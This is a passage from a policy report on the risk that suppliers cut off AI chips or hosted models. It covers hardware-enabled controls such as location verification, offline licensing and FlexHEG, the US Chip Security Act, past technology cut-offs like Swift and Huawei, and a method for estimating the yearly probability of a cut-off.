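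Testing cannot rule out a hidden function either. If the function responds only to one particular 128-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Testing can prove that a hidden function exists, but finding nothing only makes some kinds less likely. A supplier's statement that no backdoor exists is therefore not proof, nor is a ministry's statement that inspectors found none.

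Even without proof that the chips are safe, the owner can block remote commands by cutting the servers off from the internet, putting the management controllers on a separate network, and installing updates by hand after testing them on one machine. These steps would not stop a timer already inside the chip. Buying in separate batches and keeping some accelerators from another maker would reduce the chance that one hidden fault stops the whole cluster.

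Staff can then enter a defensible survival time for a stop command in the inventory, even though nobody knows whether such a command exists. If the maker could reach the cluster or install updates through a connection, the cautious entry is zero. If staff have isolated the cluster and run it that way under a normal workload, they can enter the same survival time as for withheld updates and note that this assumes no hidden timer. For the invented tax authority, that would be 365 days.

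## Judging proposals to build controls into chips

Researchers and legislators have proposed building hardware-enabled mechanisms into future accelerators before export. These are functions in a chip or its firmware that let someone verify or restrict how or where the chip runs. An importing state should ask what would happen to the chip under each proposal if the supplier did nothing. Under most proposals it would keep working, but under offline licensing it would slow down or stop.

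*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these proposals, drawing on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The table lists five proposals, starting with the one that gives the supplier the least power.

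| Proposal | What the supplier could do | What the chip needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Check roughly where a chip is | A secret key, and software that answers timed messages | In use in a software form |
| Usage reporting | Learn how much computing a chip has done | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Ordinary counters exist, tamper-resistant ones need research |
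| Limits on linking chips | Cap the size of a cluster | Encrypted links that accept only approved chips | Research |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip by not renewing its licence | Circuits that check signatures, and a protected counter or clock | Research |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Enforce rules that can change after the sale | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Research |

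### Location verification

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives

distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

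Delay can only loosen this bound. The chip cannot sign a number before receiving it, so its reply cannot be early, but it can be late for many innocent reasons. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the landmark, the cable between them takes a 600 km route, and switching and signing add 3 milliseconds. The reply takes 9 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 900 km of the landmark. A slow reply therefore does not show that a chip is in a forbidden country, though a fast one can show that it is not.

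The bound holds only if the secret key stays inside the chip and the signal travels by fibre. If the key gets out, another device could answer in the chip's place. Radio covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the signal might have travelled by radio, the bound for the same 10 milliseconds is 1,500 km.

The test is more useful when countries are farther apart. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies over fibre to a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds cannot be there. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign.

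Telling small neighbours apart is harder still. If a landmark is 20 km from the nearest border, only a reply within 0.2 milliseconds proves the chip is on the same side, which leaves almost no time for signing. Several landmarks together narrow the area, but each has the same limitation. Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are about a kilometre apart at the causeway, so timing could not reliably show which side a chip was on. If American rules treated the two countries differently, officials would have to rely on inspections or paperwork. A small state can help honest owners by hosting a landmark close to its main data centres, provided the supplier trusts it.

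Location verification does not shorten survival time, because a chip that fails the test keeps running. However, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could help authorities deactivate chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Deactivating them would require a separate disabling function, so a buyer should ask what happens if a chip misses a reply.

A cluster isolated from outside networks is the safest kind against remote commands, but it cannot reply to the landmark servers used to check a chip's location. Its owner would have to either accept inspections or open a connection that carries only location messages.

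### Usage reporting and limits on linking chips

A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. The chip signs the total, and the supplier or an inspector compares it with what the owner declared. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so their counts are weak evidence when an owner wants to cheat.

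Suppliers can learn a good deal without better meters. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten model designs, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to hide the training. For a ministry, the main problem is confidentiality. A meter could show a foreign company that the ministry had started training its own model, though it would not reveal the text the model processes.

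Limits on linking chips would restrict an importing state's ability to train large models more than its ability to run them. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data quickly, while a finished model can often run on a handful. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypting the connections between chips, which could confirm how a cluster is put together and cap its size. A cap of 256 accelerators would not affect a ministry's eight-accelerator server, but it would have stopped the training of Korea's A.X K1, which used up to 1,536.

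A cap set at the factory would leave existing services running. Requiring the supplier's signature for every new connection in a cluster could shorten survival time, because staff could not replace a failed accelerator during a cut-off, even if they had a spare. A buyer should therefore insist that its own staff can pair replacements.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. It needs no constant connection, because staff could carry each new licence to the server room on a memory stick. The process has four steps:

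1. The chip produces a random number, which its owner sends to the licensor with the chip's identity.
2. If the licensor agrees to renew, it signs a licence that contains the number and an allowance of time or computation.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built in at the factory. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
4. The chip counts down the allowance and slows or stops when it reaches zero.

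The extra circuits would be small. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that places thousands of security blocks across a chip, each able to halt part of it. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Protecting the circuits from tampering by a skilled owner with a laboratory is much harder.

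If licences last 90 days, the importing state has at most 90 days of licensed use once renewal stops, and gets the full 90 on every chip only if it renewed them all just before the cut-off. If it renews each licence only on expiry, a cut-off at a random moment leaves each chip between zero and 90 days, or 45 on average. If the licensor allows early renewal and staff renew every week, at least 83 days remain.

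The state should also renew the licences for all its chips at the same time. In the earlier example, a cluster has 1,000 accelerators and needs 700. If their 90-day licences expire evenly over the period and are not renewed, about 11 accelerators stop each day and the cluster falls below 700 after 27 days.

The next table shows how licensing would affect the invented tax authority's own servers, which could otherwise run for 365 days. As before, the assumptions are a 5 per cent chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, a cost of €200,000 for each lost day, and no fallback.

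| Licence length (days) | Longest survival after renewal stops (days) | Expected yearly loss if renewed on expiry | Expected yearly loss if renewed weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | €145,000 | €145,000 |
| 30 | 30 | €54,000 | €0 |
| 90 | 90 | €18,000 | €0 |
| 365 | 365 | €4,400 | €0 |

Frequent renewal removes the loss from a short cut-off, but gives little protection against a long one. If the supplier refused licences for a year, servers on 90-day licences would be down for at least 275 days. If the chance of such a refusal is 1 per cent a year, it adds at least €550,000 to the expected yearly loss.

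The longest survival time is also the longest that a smuggled chip would keep working after the supplier stopped renewing its licence. Shorter licences would therefore let the supplier stop smuggled chips sooner, but they would make the importing state less secure. A supplier could ease this conflict by giving trusted governments longer licences than private resellers, although smugglers would then have more reason to steal from governments.

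It also matters whether a licence limits operations or time. A fixed number of operations, enough for 90 days at full load, would last 180 days at half load, so during a cut-off the state could stretch the licence by shutting down less important services. It could not stretch a licence that expires on a set date, which also requires a clock that keeps running when the server has no power.

Isolating a cluster protects it from a stop command but not from an expired licence. A supplier could also cause a shutdown without intending to. If the licensor went bankrupt or lost its signing system to a cyberattack, chips would stop worldwide as their licences ran out. A buyer could ask for an emergency licence, held in escrow by a third party, to cover such failures.

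### Flexible guarantees

FlexHEG, a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would place a second processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" checks all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip against a set of rules. Because the rules are software, whoever controls them could replace them after the sale. A chip that at first only reports very large training runs could later block them.

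Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of scattered blocks, but Ansari notes that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend an open-source design for the guarantee processor's security core, so that outsiders can inspect it. An importing state would still struggle to confirm that the factory built what the design shows, for the same reasons that it cannot rule out a hidden circuit in an H100.

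For a state that imports chips, the central question about FlexHEG is who can change the rules the chips enforce. A ministry that buys chips under mild rules could face strict ones three years later after installing only a signed update.

None of this hardware is close to delivery. Ansari cites one review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and another that estimated development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough chips had them. On that estimate, if the leading chip companies started now, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Accelerators bought in the next year or two will therefore lack these circuits. A maker could put a weaker licence check into firmware much sooner, which is another reason to test updates before installing them.

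### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have focused on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act has changed a good deal since Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025, but no published version is known to require disablement.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and would have had to require any it judged appropriate. It could thus have imposed a disabling function later by regulation, without another vote in Congress.

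The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's urgency to an indictment a week earlier, which charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

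This version replaced the single requirement with a choice of mechanisms. Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and does not mention disablement. It estimates that the bill would cost the Bureau of Industry and Security $12 million over 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff, which suggests a fairly modest system of checks. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that Commerce would choose among the mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also makes the sound objection that the bill should require random inspections rather than "periodic" ones, since an owner with warning could move incriminating equipment.

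On 28 June Huizenga offered a further version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It gives the clearest answer on kill switches, providing that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Its list of things to study no longer includes the passage about modifying illicitly acquired chips.

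That clause does not require a disabling function, but it does not ban one either. The amendment does not change Commerce's other enforcement powers, and it lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later assessment. A lawyer could argue that these might include a disabling function, although it would be hard to claim that Congress had asked for one.

The amendment would also affect importing states in ways unrelated to kill switches. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. It could set different requirements for different regions and parties, so an ally might face lighter checks than its neighbour. American companies that keep continuous control of their chips could simply attest that they had accounted for them all. A ministry running its own cluster could do so only if Commerce judged it reliable, and might otherwise face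 audits or location checks. A state that moved its AI from an American cloud to its own servers to reduce its exposure could therefore attract closer monitoring.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

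Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Some form of tracking is therefore feasible, though a determined smuggler might be able to defeat it.

In July 2026 legislators moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objection. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress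 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed.

As of 5 December 2026, the final text of the defence bill had not been published, so it was not settled whether the bill would include the act, or in what wording. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. But in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure removed from that year's bill. When the text is published, officials in an importing state should check whether it still contains the clause on kill switches, which mechanisms it lists as options, and whether Commerce can add others later.

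### The case for controls

Supporters' first aim is to catch smugglers. If the smuggling estimate cited earlier is even roughly right, paperwork and occasional inspections have failed. A location check could reveal which reseller's chips had stopped responding to checks, and Commerce could then refuse that reseller's next licence, though the smuggled chips would still work. Honest owners could prove at little expense that they still held their chips.

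Better checks might also replace restrictions on whole countries. When the United States fears that chips are being smuggled through a third country, it can restrict exports to that entire country, as it did in November 2026 with the licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three others. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports could make such restrictions unnecessary, but concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. The June amendment asks Commerce only for recommendations on more flexible export rules, so a state could accept tracking without getting easier access to chips.

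The most ambitious argument for these controls is that they could help verify treaties. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would suspect the other of cheating, and that suspicion would push both to race ahead. Meters or FlexHEG processors could let each side verify the other's compliance without seeing its models or data. States with no frontier developers would benefit too, since a dangerous race would also endanger them.

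Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. They would have to come into wide use while a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips, and that period may end before the mechanisms are ready. Ansari suggests a realistic standard borrowed from nuclear inspections, under which a chip need not resist every attack if tampering leaves visible evidence.

### Objections and shared authority

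Nvidia's main objection during the H20 dispute was that hackers could exploit any kill switch. This is a strong argument against a remote stop command, because an attacker who obtained the signing key could disable chips used by hospitals and power companies in many countries at once. It is a weaker argument against location checks, which have no shutdown function to exploit, though they still add code that may contain flaws. With offline licensing, an attacker who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running but could not immediately stop anyone else's. To do that, the attacker would have to block renewals until the licences expired, which gives defenders time if the licences are long.

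Critics also fear that buyers will lose trust in American chips. Calls for tracking functions had contributed to the H20 dispute well before the House committee approved the bill. The June amendment partly addresses this concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them. The waiver would protect Nvidia's sales, but customers could not rely on it because Commerce alone would decide when to use it.

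The third objection, that these controls concentrate power, is harder to answer. With offline licensing or FlexHEG, one government could stop chips in another country's ministries, possibly during a trade dispute between the two. O'Gara and colleagues propose that rules "agreed by democratic nations" govern access to large-scale computing. This would spread the power more widely, but many importing states would have no say in the rules.

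One possible response is to share authority over disablement, so that several states must consent before a chip stops. Cryptography makes this practical in principle, since a chip can require signatures from several governments as easily as from one. But sharing control of renewal can make a shutdown easier, because any government whose signature is required to keep the chip running could withhold it.

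Suppose that n states each hold one key, and a licence is valid if m of them sign it. The chips stop when too few states remain willing to sign, which takes

n − m + 1 refusals

If five states hold keys and all must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down, which is worse for the owner than depending on a single licensor. If only three must sign, a shutdown takes three refusals. If only two must sign, it takes four, and an importing state that holds one of the keys needs just one other state to sign to keep its chips running.

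Lowering m also weakens the control. If one signature is enough, no coalition can stop the chips of a state that holds a key, and one careless or corrupt government could license any number of smuggled chips. Requiring two or three signatures out of five is a reasonable compromise if the key-holders are independent. Four close allies of the United States might all refuse to sign under American pressure.

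FlexHEG could use the reverse arrangement, in which chips run by default and a stop order needs several signatures. That would suit importing states better, because a missing message or a failed server would never stop a chip. But an owner could block the order by isolating the chip, so suppliers worried about smuggling would probably prefer licences.

Either arrangement would fail if the chipmaker could bypass it. Nvidia is under American jurisdiction and signs its own firmware, so the United States could order an update that removed the other states' keys. The same group of states would therefore also have to approve firmware updates, and the chip would have to enforce that rule from the factory onwards. No government has yet offered to share its authority in this way, and an importing state that wanted this would have to negotiate for it.

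## Estimating how likely a cut-off is from past cases

The expected-loss formula needs a yearly probability for every cut-off on the list, and the tax authority's decision about a fallback depended on whether that probability was above or below 6.7 per cent. Hosted AI models are too new for their history alone to provide these probabilities. States have depended on other foreign technologies for much longer, and suppliers have sometimes withheld them.

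### Nine cut-offs and one that has not happened

| Case | What the supplier withheld | Notice | Duration | Effect | How the target adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS (US) | Full accuracy | Standing policy | About ten years, to May 2000 | Positions up to ten times less accurate | Correction signals, then Galileo and BeiDou |
| Encryption software (US) | Full-strength versions | Standing rules | Most of the 1990s | Weaker security abroad | Foreign and open-source software |
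| Iranian banks (EU, 2012) | Swift payment messages | About two days | Nearly four years, then again for some from 2018 | Oil revenue fell by over 40 per cent, partly because of other sanctions | Barter, gold and exchange houses |
| Russian banks (EU, 2022) | Swift payment messages | Ten days | No reported end | Harder payments abroad, but exports continued | A domestic network begun in 2014 |
| Huawei phones (US, 2019) | Google's apps and services | None for new models | No reported end | Phone sales outside China collapsed | Its own operating system |
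| Huawei chips (US, 2020) | Contract chipmaking at TSMC | 120 days | No reported end | Revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021 | Stockpiles, then chips from SMIC |
| Rare earths (China, 2025) | Seven elements, unless licensed | None | Still in force | Some car plants stopped briefly | Stocks, licences and other suppliers |
| Nexperia chips (China, 2025) | Exports from a Chinese factory | None | About five weeks | Carmakers cut production | Stocks, while governments negotiated |
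| Nexperia wafers (Dutch management, 2025) | Silicon wafers for the same factory | Little or none | Unresolved in November 2026 | The factory lost its usual wafers | Chinese wafers |
| Chipmaking machines in Taiwan | Nothing so far | – | – | – | – |

### Controls on a technology

Until 2000 the United States deliberately blurred the public GPS signal to deny enemies its full precision. Allies received the same blurred signal as everyone else outside the military, but they could cheaply correct part of the error by using a ground station at a known position to measure it and broadcast a correction. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) ended the blurring from midnight on 1 May.

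The European Union still agreed to fund its own satellite system, Galileo, in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped blurring the GPS signal, because its members wanted a system that Washington could not easily turn off in a political conflict. The American government later decided to buy new satellites without the blurring feature, according to its page *Selective Availability*. But according to its published answers to questions about *Selective Availability*, the military was developing ways to deny the signal region by region instead.

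European governments approved Galileo in 1999 and planned to have it running in 2008, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. It began operating in 2016, eight years late by the EU auditors' count, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*. China's BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports a retired military official's account that the project grew out of an embarrassment during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. This is one person's recollection, but fear of being denied GPS was a sufficient motive whether or not the account is true.

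In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Browsers that American companies sold abroad used 40-bit keys, while the domestic versions used 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one such key in three and a half hours with a network of workstations. Programmers abroad wrote their own strong encryption. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000.

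China's rare-earth controls have been harder to evade. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, Beijing began to require a licence for each export of seven of these metals to any country. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for about a week that May.

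In October 2025 China announced wider controls that covered even foreign products containing its rare earths, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the latest extension lasts only two months. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, separate curbs on minerals bound for the United States. Short renewals let China keep the option of threatening restrictions while the two governments negotiate.

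### Sanctions on a named target

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. Swift says it must obey EU law and has no authority to decide on sanctions. It disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions in March 2012 and reconnected many of them in January 2016.

In November 2018 Swift suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU still supported the nuclear agreement that the United States had left in May. Swift said it acted to protect the stability of the financial system. Global Custodian's *Russian banks' disconnection from SWIFT is a hammer blow* attributes the suspension to American pressure, a reason Swift never gave. If that is right, using a supplier outside American jurisdiction gave Iran little protection from Washington.

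Iran's oil export revenue fell from $92.5 billion to $52 billion after its 2012 disconnection from Swift, according to Global Custodian. Part of that fall must have come from an EU ban on buying Iranian oil, which took effect the same summer, so the figures do not measure the effect of losing Swift alone.

On 2 March 2022, six days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU published its ban on seven Russian banks using SWIFT, which took effect on 12 March (DLA Piper, 2022). Zhou (2022) cites reporting that the EU spared Sberbank and Gazprombank so that its members could pay for Russian oil and gas. In June, the EU cut off Sberbank as well.

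Russia's central bank started building a domestic messaging network, SPFS, after an earlier threat of exclusion from SWIFT in 2014, according to IESE Insight. The economists Mesbah Sharaf and Abdelhalem Shahen argue in Asia Times that SPFS cushioned the effect of the later ban but was not equivalent to SWIFT, because few foreign banks were connected to it. They attribute Russia's strong exports after the ban largely to high oil prices, which would have made any payment system look more effective than it was.

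When Huawei lost access to Google software, the US Commerce Department issued a 90-day licence that let American companies keep updating existing Huawei phones, and renewed it repeatedly until August 2020. In May 2020 Washington also extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and gave TSMC 120 days to finish orders already in production. Huawei bought all the chips it could and later sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. It kept launching phones with stockpiled TSMC chips into 2021, but it had no new advanced chip until August 2023, when it released a phone with one made by SMIC.

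The American rule also burdened an ally. In July 2020 the British government told its mobile operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, because the rule had made the company's future components harder to trust.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of it under an emergency law that nobody had invoked since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). The government believed that the chief executive was moving technology and production abroad.

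China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan within days. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from there. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that Honda, a Japanese company, had to cut production at a plant in Canada, although neither Japan nor Canada was involved in the dispute. Chips began leaving China again in early November, and the Dutch government gave up control on the 19th.

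By then the Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan factory. In *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, the Chinese arm's top executive says it reached mass production with new wafers in less than 11 months. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the two halves were still apart in November 2026. The Dutch half is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). So even when governments lift an export ban within weeks, the supply chain can still be divided a year later.

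### The reported switch in Taiwan

In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that the two companies could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* relays Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that ASML could force a shut-off remotely as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. ASML declined to comment to TNW (2024).

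Nobody has used such a switch, so the report is evidence that a shutdown is possible but can't be used to estimate how often one would happen. If someone did use it, accelerators already installed elsewhere would keep running. But TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its competitors sell, so all importing states would struggle to get replacements at the same time, even those on good terms with Washington.

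### Who lost access, and how

Five of the nine cut-offs targeted a particular opponent: Iran, Russia, Huawei (twice) and Nexperia's Chinese arm. The other four also hurt countries the supplier had no dispute with. The wording of the control explains most of the difference. Friendly countries kept their access when a government named certain banks or a company, but lost it when the government restricted a technology or everything leaving a factory. The June 2026 order resembles the second kind of control because it named two models and applied to every foreign national.

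The exporting state also decides which importers count as friends. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American technology and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the rule put some allies in this capped middle tier, and that they objected.

In five of the nine cases, the supplier refused to deliver goods or full-strength software. In three it refused or degraded a service, and in the case of Huawei's phones it withheld licences. None of the nine involved switching off a device. No government is known to have ordered either of the two remote shutdowns described earlier, of stolen tractors and of solar inverters. Refusals to supply AI models or chips therefore deserve more of officials' attention than a hidden stop command.

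Substitutes took very different lengths of time to obtain or build. Encryption software could cross a border in a day. Nexperia's Chinese arm says it needed less than 11 months to replace wafers for simple chips. Huawei needed about two years to put its own operating system on phones and three to obtain a new advanced chip. Galileo took 17 years from approval to first services. Russia's payment network was still only a partial substitute eight years after work on it began, because a payment network is of little use until others join it.

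### Why a simple count misleads

The cases above are well known because they caused trouble. Counting them can't give a yearly rate, because the list leaves out all the years in which Google served Huawei and Swift carried Iranian payments without incident. That omission makes cut-offs look more common than they are. The list also leaves out licence refusals that newspapers never reported, which makes cut-offs look rarer.

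Counts of past cut-offs also leave out threats that worked. American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia's chief executive should go if the company was to avoid trade restrictions, according to the Associated Press (2025). The executive lost the post, and the warning became public through a court filing. Malaysia similarly retreated from Huawei servers without the supplier having to withhold anything. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner argues that the most successful episodes of pressure tend to end at the threat stage, which biases any study that looks only at sanctions a government imposed.

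Substitution in AI may not follow the older timetables. A ministry with suitable servers can download an open-weight model in hours. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so replacing last year's model keeps getting easier. But a state that loses its supply of accelerators faces a delay closer to Huawei's three years.

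The substitute may also fall short on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 software flaws. It never produced the most severe kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged about 20. A national cyber-defence team would notice that gap, though a tax office might not.

### Do cut-offs achieve their aims?

A government has more reason to order a cut-off if it expects the cut-off to work, so the long-disputed success rate of economic sanctions is relevant here. The best-known estimate comes from the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or about 34 per cent. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got the policy result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions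 contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. He judged that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others, that the target never made the concession in eight, that six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and that three were too unclear to classify. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4 per cent of all the cases studied.

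The two sides disagree mainly about what should count as a success. Pape asks whether sanctions can replace force, so he counts a case that ended in an invasion as a failure for sanctions. Elliott replied in 1998 that governments usually combine sanctions with other tools, and that a partial contribution should still count. Pape's test is better for a state deciding whether to rely on sanctions instead of an army, but the broader test is more useful for an importing state, because a cut-off that only helps to extract a concession still harms that state.

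Hufbauer and his co-authors also found that friendly states give way to pressure more readily than hostile ones. An ally should worry about this more than about the overall rate, because pressure that works on allies will often end at the threat stage and go uncounted.

Even if Pape's figure of 4 per cent is right, it should give importing states little reassurance, because governments have kept imposing sanctions for decades despite poor results. Many technology controls also seek no concession and are meant to keep a capability out of certain hands. The June 2026 order demanded nothing from any foreign government, so a low chance of changing foreign policies could not have deterred anyone from issuing it.

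### What restrains a supplier state

Lost revenue is the most obvious restraint on a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American AI companies earn a growing share of their income abroad. Washington has acted on such concerns before, relaxing controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Huawei, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

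Lost trust hurts the supplier more slowly than retaliation does and is harder to repair, as Europe's funding of Galileo even after the GPS signal improved suggests. China retaliated within days of the Dutch seizure of Nexperia, threatening car production on three continents. Few importing states could retaliate against the United States on that scale.

Reiners uses the first of these restraints to argue that European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He reasons that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. This is a good argument that deliberate coercion by AI cut-off is unlikely in normal times. It is a much weaker argument that an unplanned cut-off is unlikely, and Reiners himself describes the June order as a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak.

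A safety scare weakens the restraint because officials act before anyone has estimated the losses. Domestic politics can also weaken it. Some of the Iranian banks that Swift reconnected in 2016 lost access again within three years, after a new American president abandoned the Iran agreement. War weakens it most. In 2022 the EU went from peacetime commerce to a published ban in under a week, and Sberbank, which was initially spared because of energy payments, was cut off three months later.

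### Turning the cases into a yearly probability

Officials first have to say exactly which event they mean. For the tax authority, take the withdrawal of the American hosted model that answers taxpayers' questions, by government order, for about as long as in June 2026. Assume that the authority belongs to an allied state. Let r be the number of orders per year that withdraw at least one American model from allied users, and s the chance that such an order covers the authority's model. If orders arrive independently and at a steady rate, the yearly probability is

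p = 1 − e^(−r × s)

When there are very few events, a common statistical correction is to add half an event to the count before dividing by the number of years. This prevents a record with no events from giving a probability of zero.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Record | American civilian technologies since 1990 | Hosted chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
| Abrupt withdrawals from allies as a group | 1 in 36 years | 1 in 4 years |
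| r | 1.5 ÷ 36 = 0.042 | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 |
| s | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| p | 1.4 per cent | 22 per cent |

Both columns count the same event, the June 2026 withdrawal. Neither includes the GPS and encryption controls, because those limited what allies received from the start and took away nothing already in use. The long record is the better guide if governments will treat AI much like earlier technologies once they get used to it, while the short record, covering the past four years, is better if AI is different.

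The values of s are judgements. At the low end, an order affects one of three large American developers, and the authority is equally likely to use any of them, so s = ⅓. At the high end, half of orders affect one developer and half affect all three, so s = ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = ⅔.

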